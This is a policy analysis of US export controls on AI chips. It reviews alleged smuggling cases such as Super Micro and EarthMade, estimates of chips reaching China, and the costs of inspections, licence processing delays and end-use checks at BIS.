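Court cases provide the most detailed evidence of how chips are diverted. In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice alleges that they steered about $2.5 billion of server orders through a company in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from American assembly lines to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

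The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy Super Micro's compliance team, then reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the Department of Commerce. According to the indictment, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers while preparing the replicas. One defendant also posed as an assistant from the warehouse's local law firm during an inspection.

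Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October. Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen added as a defendant on 8 December, allegedly used his companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and customers in China. Prosecutors say one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Shao and Chang are at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

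In another large case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California, on 1 October 2026. He allegedly smuggled servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 under false end-user documents. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. Shipping companies are normally paid to move goods, so a bank might notice such large payments from them before an export officer does.

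The smaller cases follow similar lines:

- In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia GPUs to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged shipments began in October 2022, the month of the first chip controls, and continued until July 2025, according to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*.
- In Florida, prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes.
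- A plea deal in a case involving a company called Hao Global covered 1,776 chips that had probably reached China, according to Epoch AI.
- In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over the alleged attempt to route chips through Thailand.

### Why known cases mislead

The number of known cases involving a country is an unreliable measure of its diversion risk, because a case becomes known only if somebody looks, finds evidence and decides to publish it. American prosecutors are more likely to find a scheme with an American supplier or a defendant living in the United States. They have much less evidence to work with when a Chinese buyer deals only with a reseller in a third country.

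Suppose two countries each leak 10,000 chips. One admits inspectors and has an active press, so half of its diversion comes to light, compared with only a tenth in the other. The first country will appear to leak 5,000 chips and the second 1,000. If ratings were based on known cases, the first would be rated worse because it is more open.

Evidence from cases also comes late. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that investigators in the California cases reconstructed the diversions months or years afterwards from shipping and payment records. An official who reads those files in 2026 learns mostly about the routes used from 2023 to 2025, and smugglers can change their route as soon as they hear of an arrest.

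Finally, a few large schemes account for most of the alleged diversion. Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted or missing chips with the combined computing power of about 282,000 H100 processors. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of these, or 89 percent. Epoch counted the two cases separately in April 2026, partly because Megaspeed's own hardware seemed to come from other suppliers. The December indictment links them, so some chips may have been counted twice. One more scheme of the same size, in a country with no known cases, would completely change the ranking.

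### How many chips reach China?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024, including those nobody detected. Its estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of around 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models (CNAS, 2025).

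Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. It first took its list of alleged diversions, discounted it for false or exaggerated claims and scaled it up for undetected cases. Its middle assumption was that a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote puts the top at 60). Nobody has measured that rate, and Epoch based its assumption partly on research into tax evasion, where about 25 percent is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33 percent is. This method gave a median of roughly 530,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025.

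For the other estimate, Epoch looked at the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. It multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. The median was about 700,000. Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion because indictments often specify quantities.

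The table uses the figures in Epoch's comparison, which include a later estimate from ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Brackets show 90 percent ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
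| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent, which weakens their agreement as confirmation. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch modelled its dealer estimate on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error probably carried over into the others. Still, all of them indicate large-scale smuggling. At Epoch's median, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power.

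For rating countries, however, the estimates are seriously limited because they measure how much arrived in China, not how much passed through each place on the way. They also leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An official can use them to check whether a set of country estimates adds up to a plausible total, but not to find the share diverted in Thailand or Brazil.

### What random checks would cost

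The direct way to measure that share is to choose sites at random and inspect them. Suppose BIS wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 5 percent of the sites in a country have a problem. If exactly 5 percent did, each random visit would have a 95 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance of *n* clean visits in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, and BIS needs that to fall to 5 percent or less:

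0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

So each country takes 59 visits, all of them clean, and 40 countries take 2,360. Under Secretary Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, which would mean about 94 visits each, on top of their other cases. He also said that enforcement staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle. With a random sample, they would mostly visit honest companies while those leads waited.

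In a country with only 60 sites, BIS needs 38 clean visits rather than 59 to support the same claim, because inspectors will have seen most of the sites. If one visit turns up a problem, the requirement rises from 59 to 93 visits, with no second problem. If inspectors overlook half of the problems they encounter, perhaps because the servers are replicas, it rises from 59 to 119 clean visits.

The calculation also assumes a complete list of sites, and a smuggler's warehouse may not be on it. It counts sites rather than chips, so a country could pass the test with problems at 4 percent of its sites even if those sites held half its chips. BIS could give larger sites a higher chance of selection, but it would need to know how many chips each site holds, which is part of what it is trying to find out. The result would also go out of date as new data centres opened. An agency of this size can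 realistically sample only a few high-volume countries this way and will need cheaper evidence for the rest.

### Country scores and diplomacy

Published proposals for rating countries mostly set conditions instead of calculating a score. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that importing countries, including allies, uphold US export controls or face strict limits on their imports. A government would then have a definite condition to meet to keep its access. But officials would still have to decide what counts as upholding the controls, and they would need most of the evidence described above to decide.

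An essay on conditional controls at rebuilding.tech argues that a blanket ban works only if it covers every country suspected of helping smugglers, and that the wider the ban, the more it hurts American firms and encourages buyers to look for other suppliers. This is a good reason to distinguish between countries, but it doesn't establish how to do so.

The Diffusion Rule assigned countries to tiers without explaining their ratings. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported the chip industry's complaint that more than 20 NATO allies, including Poland and the Czech Republic, were "inexplicably" missing from the top tier for low-risk countries. If BIS had published even a rough risk estimate for each country, Poland could have disputed its number or offered to fix a weakness.

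The usual objection is that such estimates would make little difference because diplomacy overrides ratings. A trade negotiator might quickly settle a country's status despite an analyst's months of careful work. The UAE's promotion and the end of the Diffusion Rule's tiers both support this objection. BIS said the tiers had damaged diplomatic relations, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) attributed that damage to the limits on allies' access to American computing power.

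But the law allows export controls to serve foreign policy as well as security, so ministers may overrule a risk estimate. If analysts write the estimate down before negotiations start, with ranges for both the volume of chips and the share diverted, a president who favours a risky country can see roughly how many chips might be diverted as a result. Diplomacy can also reduce the risk, if a government agrees to open its customs records or prosecute smugglers in return for better treatment. Analysts should wait until the records arrive before lowering their estimate.

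Publishing the numbers would be harder, because some would rest on intelligence and some would offend governments whose help the inspectors need. BIS could instead share the numbers in confidence with the congressional committees that oversee it.

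## How a licence application is processed and how long it takes

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to send 50 servers containing 400 Nvidia H200 chips to a Malaysian cloud company. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for the sale. The manufacturer applies through BIS's online portal and attaches documents about the buyer and the intended use. The regulations then set a timetable, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

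A BIS licensing officer has nine calendar days for a first review. BIS screens the companies against its internal watch lists, and it can return an application that contains errors or lacks information. The officer then refers the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which may decide they don't need to see certain types of application. Each department that takes part has 30 days to recommend approving, denying or returning the application.

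BIS can process an application in about 39 days if the reviewing agencies agree. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee. Either way, BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days of receiving it. The 90-day count pauses only in a few circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

### Information in separate systems

The reviewers in our example need to know who owns the Malaysian company and whether it is likely to resell the servers. BIS may already have looked into this in a "Bona Fides Information Report", which assesses the risk that a foreign party will divert or misuse American goods. But an official at another department may never see the report.

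In its June 2025 review, GAO traced the problem to the agencies' computer systems. BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified Department of Defense system. It keeps the risk reports on a separate classified website that only a few officials outside BIS can open. Others can request access, but this takes time. Department of Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know a report exists, and so may not think to look for it.

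When a case goes to dispute, BIS sends the relevant information to all the departments by classified email. Some reviewers have therefore recommended denial just to start a dispute and see that information. Senior officials then have to spend time discussing an application that may have no opponents.

BIS acknowledged that no single system holds everything the reviewers need. It suggested changing its own system to pass documents to the classified one and creating a portal for classified material that all reviewers could use. The Department of Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to give the other departments easier access.

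### Conditions and disputes

Departments often agree to a sale only if the licence includes conditions. A condition might forbid the Malaysian company from moving the servers to another site without permission. Reviewers told GAO that they put considerable effort into drafting these conditions and consider them critical to managing security risks.

Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed to them in committee. The officials discovered this only when they later searched old licences for precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said the conditions in three cases repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and those in the other two concerned items or uses outside the transaction.

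If BIS's account is right, the removals probably did little direct damage. Seven licences are also very few compared with the tens of thousands BIS handles each year, and GAO did not estimate how often this happened. But a reviewer who cannot rely on a condition staying in the licence has more reason to recommend denial. BIS said it agreed in 2023 to send such conditions to dispute instead of removing them. This protects the other departments but, according to BIS, lengthens processing times.

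Disputes go first to the Operating Committee, where officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy discuss the case and a chair from Commerce decides it. Any of the four departments can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a board of the departments' secretaries, and finally to the President.

This procedure works only if disputes are fairly rare. In January 2024, BIS official Eileen Albanese said the October 2023 chip rules had caused so many disagreements that they overwhelmed the Operating Committee, which was "never designed to handle a large quantity of cases in dispute", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024). The other departments had needed time to understand the new rules. Albanese said that BIS had resolved most of the problems and that processing times would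 improve.

### How long licences take

The average processing time for licence applications rose between 2023 and 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, in an average of 38 days. The average for calendar year 2024 was 60 days, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days.

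Most of the increase from 38 to 62 days came before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, though critics usually compare the two figures and blame the current administration. Fiscal year 2023 ended in September 2023, just before BIS issued the chip rules that led to many disputes.

The chip industry's association, SIA, collected separate figures from its members, whose licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Bloomberg's reporting in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The licences covered older chips as well as the most advanced. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chip exports to allies need a licence only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If that is right, these were unusually difficult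 cases, and their average is a poor guide to how long our Malaysian application would take.

| Applications covered | Period | Number processed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All BIS licences | Fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| All BIS licences | Calendar year 2024 | Not given | 60 days |
| All BIS licences | Calendar year 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |
| SIA members' chip exports to allies | January to June 2025 | Not given | 76 days |

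BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, which it described as expeditious because the legal benchmark is 90 days. But the 90-day limit applies to each application, and thousands could have taken longer even with that average. The annual report did not include a median or the share of cases that missed the deadline.

### How many applications are waiting

A simple rule from the study of queues, known as Little's law, gives a rough estimate of the number of applications in progress at any time:

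Cases in progress = applications arriving per day × average days each takes

BIS publishes the number it processes rather than the number that arrive, so the calculation has to treat the two as equal.

- Fiscal year 2023: 37,943 ÷ 365 × 38 ≈ 3,950 cases
- Calendar year 2025: 30,500 ÷ 365 × 62 ≈ 5,180 cases

By this estimate, BIS had about 31 percent more applications on its hands in 2025 than in 2023, although it processed 20 percent fewer.

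The true number may be considerably higher, because BIS can calculate a processing time only for applications it has finished. Suppose exporters file 1,000 applications in a year. BIS decides 900 of them in an average of 40 days and leaves the other 100, all filed in January, undecided. Its average for the year will be 40 days, and the formula will give about 99 applications in progress. But the 100 undecided applications are also in progress, so the real number is about twice that. When BIS decides them, its average will jump, and it will appear to slow down while it is clearing the backlog.

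Some evidence suggests this happened in 2025. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number of licences BIS processed fell by roughly 25 percent that year, while another source said applications fell by 15 percent. If both are right, and BIS kept up with arrivals in 2024, it processed about 40,700 applications in 2024, received about 34,600 in 2025, and ended 2025 with about 4,000 more undecided applications than it started with. This estimate rests on rounded numbers from anonymous sources, so it shows only that the backlog could be much larger than the official average implies.

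In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many it had processed. She also asked whether the dispute committees were still meeting regularly.

The House of Representatives' *H.R. 8289* (2026), which Democrat Gregory Meeks and Republican Darrell Issa introduced in April, would make such reporting routine. BIS would have to report every quarter how many applications were on hold, with another department or awaiting a signature, according to CongressDocket's *H.R. 8289*. It would also have to give average and median processing times by country and type of item. Congress could then see how long chip applications for Malaysia take, which nobody can work out from the current figures. The bill would also direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days and would order an audit of the review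 process, its sponsors said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*.

### What exporters report

Two surveys from 2026 describe much longer delays than the official average. CSIS surveyed technology exporters between January and March and received 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry. Of those who answered the question, 56 percent reported average review times of more than 180 days and 33 percent reported more than 300 days. Only 22 percent reported averages within the legal limit.

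More than half of the firms said they had lost business because of the delays. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out the status of their applications. Smaller exporters are less able to afford this.

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran its own survey in July. It also had 31 respondents, though only 20 or 21 answered some of the questions. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reported that 66 percent had licence applications pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. Fifty-six percent said comparable licences took one to three months before this administration.

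In the council's survey, 30 percent of respondents thought that BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for the other export-control agencies. This suggests that companies think the main problem is inside BIS, although exporters have limited information about where their applications are stuck.

These results conflict with the 62-day average less than they seem to. BIS's figure is an average across applications for every kind of licence, including those for firearms, while the surveys count each company equally, whether it filed two applications or two hundred. CSIS distributed its survey through three industry associations with an interest in faster licensing, and acknowledged that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Almost all of its respondents were large companies.

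Sales to China account for part of the difference too. In the CSIS survey, firms that named China as a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the rest. The second group had only seven firms, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. But even 135 days is over the legal limit, which suggests the delays are not confined to companies selling to China.

The surveys are most useful for what they reveal about pending cases, which the official average leaves out.

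### Why reviews slowed

The number of applications alone cannot explain the delays. Between 2010 and 2014, average processing time fell from 31 days to 23 while the number of applications rose from about 22,000 to 31,000, according to Export Law Blog. BIS handled roughly as many applications in 2014 as in 2025, but its average processing time was little more than a third as long.

The applications have probably become harder to review. Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024) reports that Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, told Congress in March 2024 that the workload had doubled since 2012 and that review times were still increasing, particularly for electronics going to China.

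#### The pauses of 2025

After the change of administration, the acting head of BIS asked to review licences and the licensing process to make sure they matched the new government's policies. Licensing officers put some applications on hold in the meantime. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* reported in February 2025 that SIA had told its members its sources knew of no formal hold.

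Bloomberg later reported a more drastic measure, citing a source who said that BIS had told its officers to suspend all licence processing temporarily and that the pause lasted for months. Bloomberg also examined photographs of an officer's written procedures, which supported the claim that the pause was in force in March 2025. Yet the headline of Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) indicates that BIS had resumed work on some licences by about the beginning of that month. In February 2026, Under Secretary Kessler reportedly drew audible groans by telling staff that there was no pause and that the agency's statistics showed no change. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this account of the meeting.

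The official average gives a rough check on these claims, and it rose by only two days from 2024. If BIS had stopped all work for two months, the roughly 5,000 applications in progress would have waited 60 days longer, and those that arrived during the stoppage about 30 days longer on average. Spread over the year's 30,500 cases, that would have raised the average by about 15 days. The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 could have added another 10 in the same way. The actual rise was smaller either because the pause was partial, because BIS handled its other cases faster, or because many of the applications it held were still undecided at the end of the year and weren't included in the average.

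#### Departures

BIS was already short of licensing officers in early 2025, two industry officials told Export Compliance Daily. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees have left since then, according to Bloomberg's review of LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews. They include at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the 12 most senior positions in Export Administration changed hands.

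Losing experienced people affects licensing more than headcount figures show. An officer who has reviewed chip exports for ten years knows which distributors have caused trouble before and what the other departments are likely to object to. A replacement can read the files but will take longer and will probably ask the exporter more questions. CSIS respondents complained that BIS lacked staff with enough semiconductor expertise and took a long time to assign an officer to an application.

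The person familiar with BIS's operations described many of those who left as disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked. Even if this is true, it doesn't change how many people remain to read applications.

#### Personal review by the under secretary

Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. He has a computer system for this. His predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications, and the regulations give the under secretary no defined role in them except to settle appeals. He reportedly tells companies that complain about delays to call him.

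BIS decides about 30,500 applications a year, or about 120 each working day. If Kessler spent five minutes on each one, he would need ten hours a day, so he can examine only a small share closely. The effect on processing times depends on whether the others go ahead without him or wait for his approval. Several CSIS respondents said that applications for China in particular seemed to be stuck at the final stage, awaiting guidance from BIS's leadership. The person familiar with the agency's operations accepted that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog.

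#### Stricter scrutiny

The administration's main defence is that it reviews licences properly, unlike its predecessor. Kessler told Congress that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been "rubber-stamping" licences, even for sensitive technology and companies on the Entity List. According to BIS, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on that list, most of them for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones.

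This is a real change in policy, and it would be reasonable to accept some delay in return for better decisions about Huawei. But 2,100 licences over four years were only 1 or 2 percent of the applications BIS processed in that time, so greater caution about Entity List companies cannot explain slow decisions on the rest. The old policy was also stricter by its end than the total suggests. Albanese said in January 2024 that BIS had probably approved few Huawei applications recently, even for low-level technology.

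BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal year 2023, which could mean that officials were careless or that most exporters applied for harmless sales. To find out which, somebody would have to re-examine a sample of the approved licences and check where the goods went.

New rules and disagreements between departments probably account for much of the rise in processing times before 2025. After that, BIS received fewer applications but did not process them faster, as one would expect of an agency that had lost staff and sent more decisions to its leadership. The shutdown also contributed, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) lists it alongside staff turnover. Nobody outside BIS can say how many days each cause added, because the agency doesn't publish how long applications spend at each stage.

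### How many officers would more applications need?

The number of licensing officers needed for a given workload follows from a short formula:

Officers = applications × hours per application ÷ hours an officer works on applications in a year

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows how many applications it receives, but GAO found that its workload measures do not include the time each task takes. *Simple Network Application Process and Multipurpose Application Form* (2024), a BIS filing about the paperwork it requires from exporters, assumes that officers spend 45 minutes on each of 78,360 submissions a year. These include product classification requests and other routine filings as well as licence applications, so 45 minutes is almost certainly too low for an application covering a large order of advanced chips.

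Suppose, purely as an assumption, that the November 2026 rule leads to 3,000 more applications a year. For comparison, PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that BIS expected about 1,000 more when it ended the special status of three chipmakers in China. BIS expected about 100 more when it relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China. Suppose also that an officer has 1,500 hours a year for applications, after leave, training and meetings.

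| Assumed hours per application | Extra hours a year | Extra officers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the paperwork estimate) | 2,250 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 24,000 | 16 |
| 20 | 60,000 | 40 |

The estimate ranges from two to 40 people, depending almost entirely on a number that BIS has not measured. Forty is about as many people as Export Administration has recently lost. The table leaves out the reviewers at Defense, Energy and State, who would receive many of the same applications. If those departments didn't hire as well, the applications would wait there instead.

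Even 20 hours of an officer's time is only two and a half working days, but the average application takes 62 calendar days. For most of that time, it is either with another department or waiting for somebody to pick it up. Hiring more officers would shorten the wait for an officer, but it would not speed up applications that need only a signature from the leadership or that the government is holding back during trade talks with China.

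Kessler has asked Congress for 38 more engineers and technical experts in Export Administration. He told the House committee that they would support enforcement by making technical assessments and determining whether past shipments had needed a licence. That work would help prosecutors but would do little to reduce the queue of new applications.

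## Checks abroad and investigations after shipment

If BIS approves the Malaysian sale, the exporter's shipping declaration will give the destination of the 50 servers, but BIS will usually have to send somebody to confirm that they are still there. This end-use check is called a post-shipment verification, while one made before BIS decides an application is called a pre-licence check. GAO found that BIS carried out 1,033 end-use checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, counting both kinds.

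### How a check works

Officials first choose which shipments to visit. The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined this step in its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which dealt with goods that might reach Russia and Belarus. The office found weaknesses in how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) picked high-risk shipments, recorded and rated the results of its visits, and followed up on suspected violations. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations. The audit was not about AI chips, but the same enforcement unit runs the checks on them.

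American officials have no police powers in Malaysia, so they can enter a data centre only if the company lets them in and the Malaysian government does not object. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits, which gives the company time to prepare. Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which names parties whose reliability it could not confirm. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. A company can therefore lose access to American goods because its government prevented a check, even if the company would have allowed it.

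During the visit, the officer tries to confirm that the company is real, received the goods and has not sent them on. Avellar and Grunewald propose a fuller procedure for data centres. The company would send an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the server racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors would check the staff's credentials, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the machines, test whether the equipment works and look for tampered labels.

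An officer can inspect all 50 of our servers, but a sample is more practical in a large data centre. If a site should hold 1,000 servers and 100 have disappeared, an officer who picks 30 serial numbers at random from the delivery records will probably pick at least one of the missing machines:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only ten servers have disappeared, the chance falls to 26 percent. Sampling is therefore good at exposing large-scale diversion but not the loss of a few machines. It also depends on the officer having a correct list and not mistaking a replica for a server, as inspectors allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger test, which verifies a chip's identity using a secret key built into it, but this takes longer and the chip must be switched on.

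Even without a list, an officer may notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner has bought. But a successful visit shows only that the servers were there that day, and the company could move them the following week. The officer also cannot tell who is using a server by looking at it, since a customer in Shenzhen can rent a machine in Johor and use it remotely. To enforce the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, BIS will need contracts and usage records as well as visits.

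### After a failed check

BIS gives each check one of three ratings. "Favourable" means that officers detected no violation, and "unfavourable" means that they found one or that the company gave false information. "Unverified" means they could not tell, perhaps because they could not find the company or account for the goods. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that on average about a quarter of checks end in an unfavourable or unverified rating. That share does not measure how many buyers divert goods, because BIS tries to visit suspicious ones and an unverified company may be innocent.

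After an unfavourable check, BIS puts the buyer on an internal watch list, so that officials look more closely at any later application that names it. BIS may also refuse a licence or add the buyer to the Unverified List or the Entity List. Agents from the nearest American field office visit the exporter to find out what it knew. BIS officials told the subcommittee that if the exporter knew nothing, they try to "knowledge them up" and expect more care next time.

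Refusing or dodging a check can have the same consequences. In September 2025, BIS added 32 parties to the Entity List, some of them for evading end-use checks, as Export Compliance Daily reported. But in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren complained that BIS had added nobody since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. She also cited press reports that the agency had held back more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. If those reports are right, officers were collecting evidence that their superiors chose not to act on, and more visits would not have changed that.

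### How many checks and officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* reports more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries for fiscal year 2024. Members of Congress still used that year's figure in June 2026, in an amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026). Neither document separates advanced chips from the other goods the bureau controls, so the number of checks on chips is not public.

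The budget request listed 12 officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. Other sources give 11, probably because the subcommittee's staff described the official in Canada as an analyst. Of the five countries on the November 2026 list, only Singapore had a resident officer at that time.

Kessler testified in July 2026 that BIS had 25 overseas enforcement officials. That figure may include posts that were funded but not yet filled, because he gave it alongside totals for positions. At a hearing in February, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove counted only 11 officers, and sending 14 more abroad in five months would be unusually quick. BIS wants to add 40 to the 25, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

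Each officer covers a region around the post. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS carried out checks related to Russian diversion in 48 countries, 39 of them within an officer's region. Dividing those 39 countries among 11 officers gives about three and a half each, but the true average is probably higher because a region can include countries where BIS made no such checks. According to the House amendment, dozens of countries have no assigned officer.

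BIS sends "Sentinel" teams of two agents from the United States to those countries, where they carry out 25 to 30 quick checks in a week. These teams made about 20 percent of the Russia-related checks. If the same share applies to all checks, the 12 resident officers made about 1,150 of the 1,440, or 96 each, roughly two a week.

Although BIS has resident officers in China, Commerce OIG (2026) reported in June that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. Low coverage would matter less if officers always picked the riskiest shipments, but the May audit gives reason to doubt that they do. Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded overall that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls for China and Hong Kong.

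### What Senate investigators found in 2024

The subcommittee's staff spent 15 months studying how American semiconductors ended up in Russian weapons. Most were ordinary chips rather than AI processors, but BIS used the same officers and computer systems for both.

The staff reported in December 2024 that BIS could visit countries outside the officers' regions only every two to three years. The Sentinel trips had no budget line, so BIS had to take money from other work to fund them. Exports to Armenia by four large American chipmakers were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, yet BIS made five checks there in two fiscal years. It made none in Georgia, another suspected route to Russia.

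Data tools were another weakness. BIS had built its main systems in 2006 and had only patched them since. Licensing staff could search for only one company at a time, and a misplaced full stop could hide a company that was already in the database. Investigators could not search the text of documents in their own case files and had to open each one. In 2022, BIS employees estimated that they spent about 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analysing it. Few employees could read Chinese sources, and one former official recalled only one colleague who was proficient in Mandarin.

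Staffing has improved since then. The enforcement unit, which includes the officers abroad, grew from 247 positions in fiscal year 2024 to 299 by July 2026. There is less sign of progress on the data tools. Kamlager-Dove still described them as outdated in early 2026, and David Peters, who heads Export Enforcement, listed advanced analytics among the things BIS would now fund (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Better search tools would probably help with the problem the May audit identified, because officials use these records to choose which sites to visit.

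### What a check costs

BIS does not publish the cost of a check, but the fiscal 2026 budget request allows a rough estimate. It included $19.452 million for "overseas enforcement" and proposed adding 18 officers to the existing 12. Congress had not granted this money.

- Cost per officer: $19.452 million ÷ 30 ≈ $648,000 a year
- Cost per check: $648,000 ÷ 96 ≈ $6,750

The estimate assumes that the money pays only for these officers, that all 30 work a full year, and that they do nothing except checks. Officers also spend time with local authorities. If checks take up half their time, the cost per check falls to about $3,400. If the 18 new officers instead arrive halfway through the year, the original estimate rises to about $9,600 per check.

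A Sentinel trip would cost about $40,000, or roughly $1,500 for each of 25 to 30 checks, if travel costs $10,000 and two agents each spend two weeks on the trip, including preparation and writing up. The estimate assumes a working year of 46 weeks and uses the enforcement unit's fiscal year 2024 cost of about $348,000 per position, including overheads.

The travelling team looks much cheaper, but it makes five or six visits a day. A visit that short may be long enough to discover that a supposed technology company is an empty flat, but not to sample serial numbers in a large data centre. If the team spent a full day at each site, it could make five visits a week at about $8,000 each, and the 59 clean visits needed to rate one country would cost about $475,000. That is small compared with the $300 million of servers in the EarthMade case, so the shortage of trained people probably limits checks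 more than the cost of each visit does.

### From a lead to a penalty

A lead can come from a failed check, a shipping record, a company's tip or another agency. An agent first needs to know whether the item required a licence. Technical staff in Export Administration answer that question, and in 2025, 33 of them supported about 150 criminal investigators. The agent can then demand records, search premises with a warrant and interview the exporter's employees.

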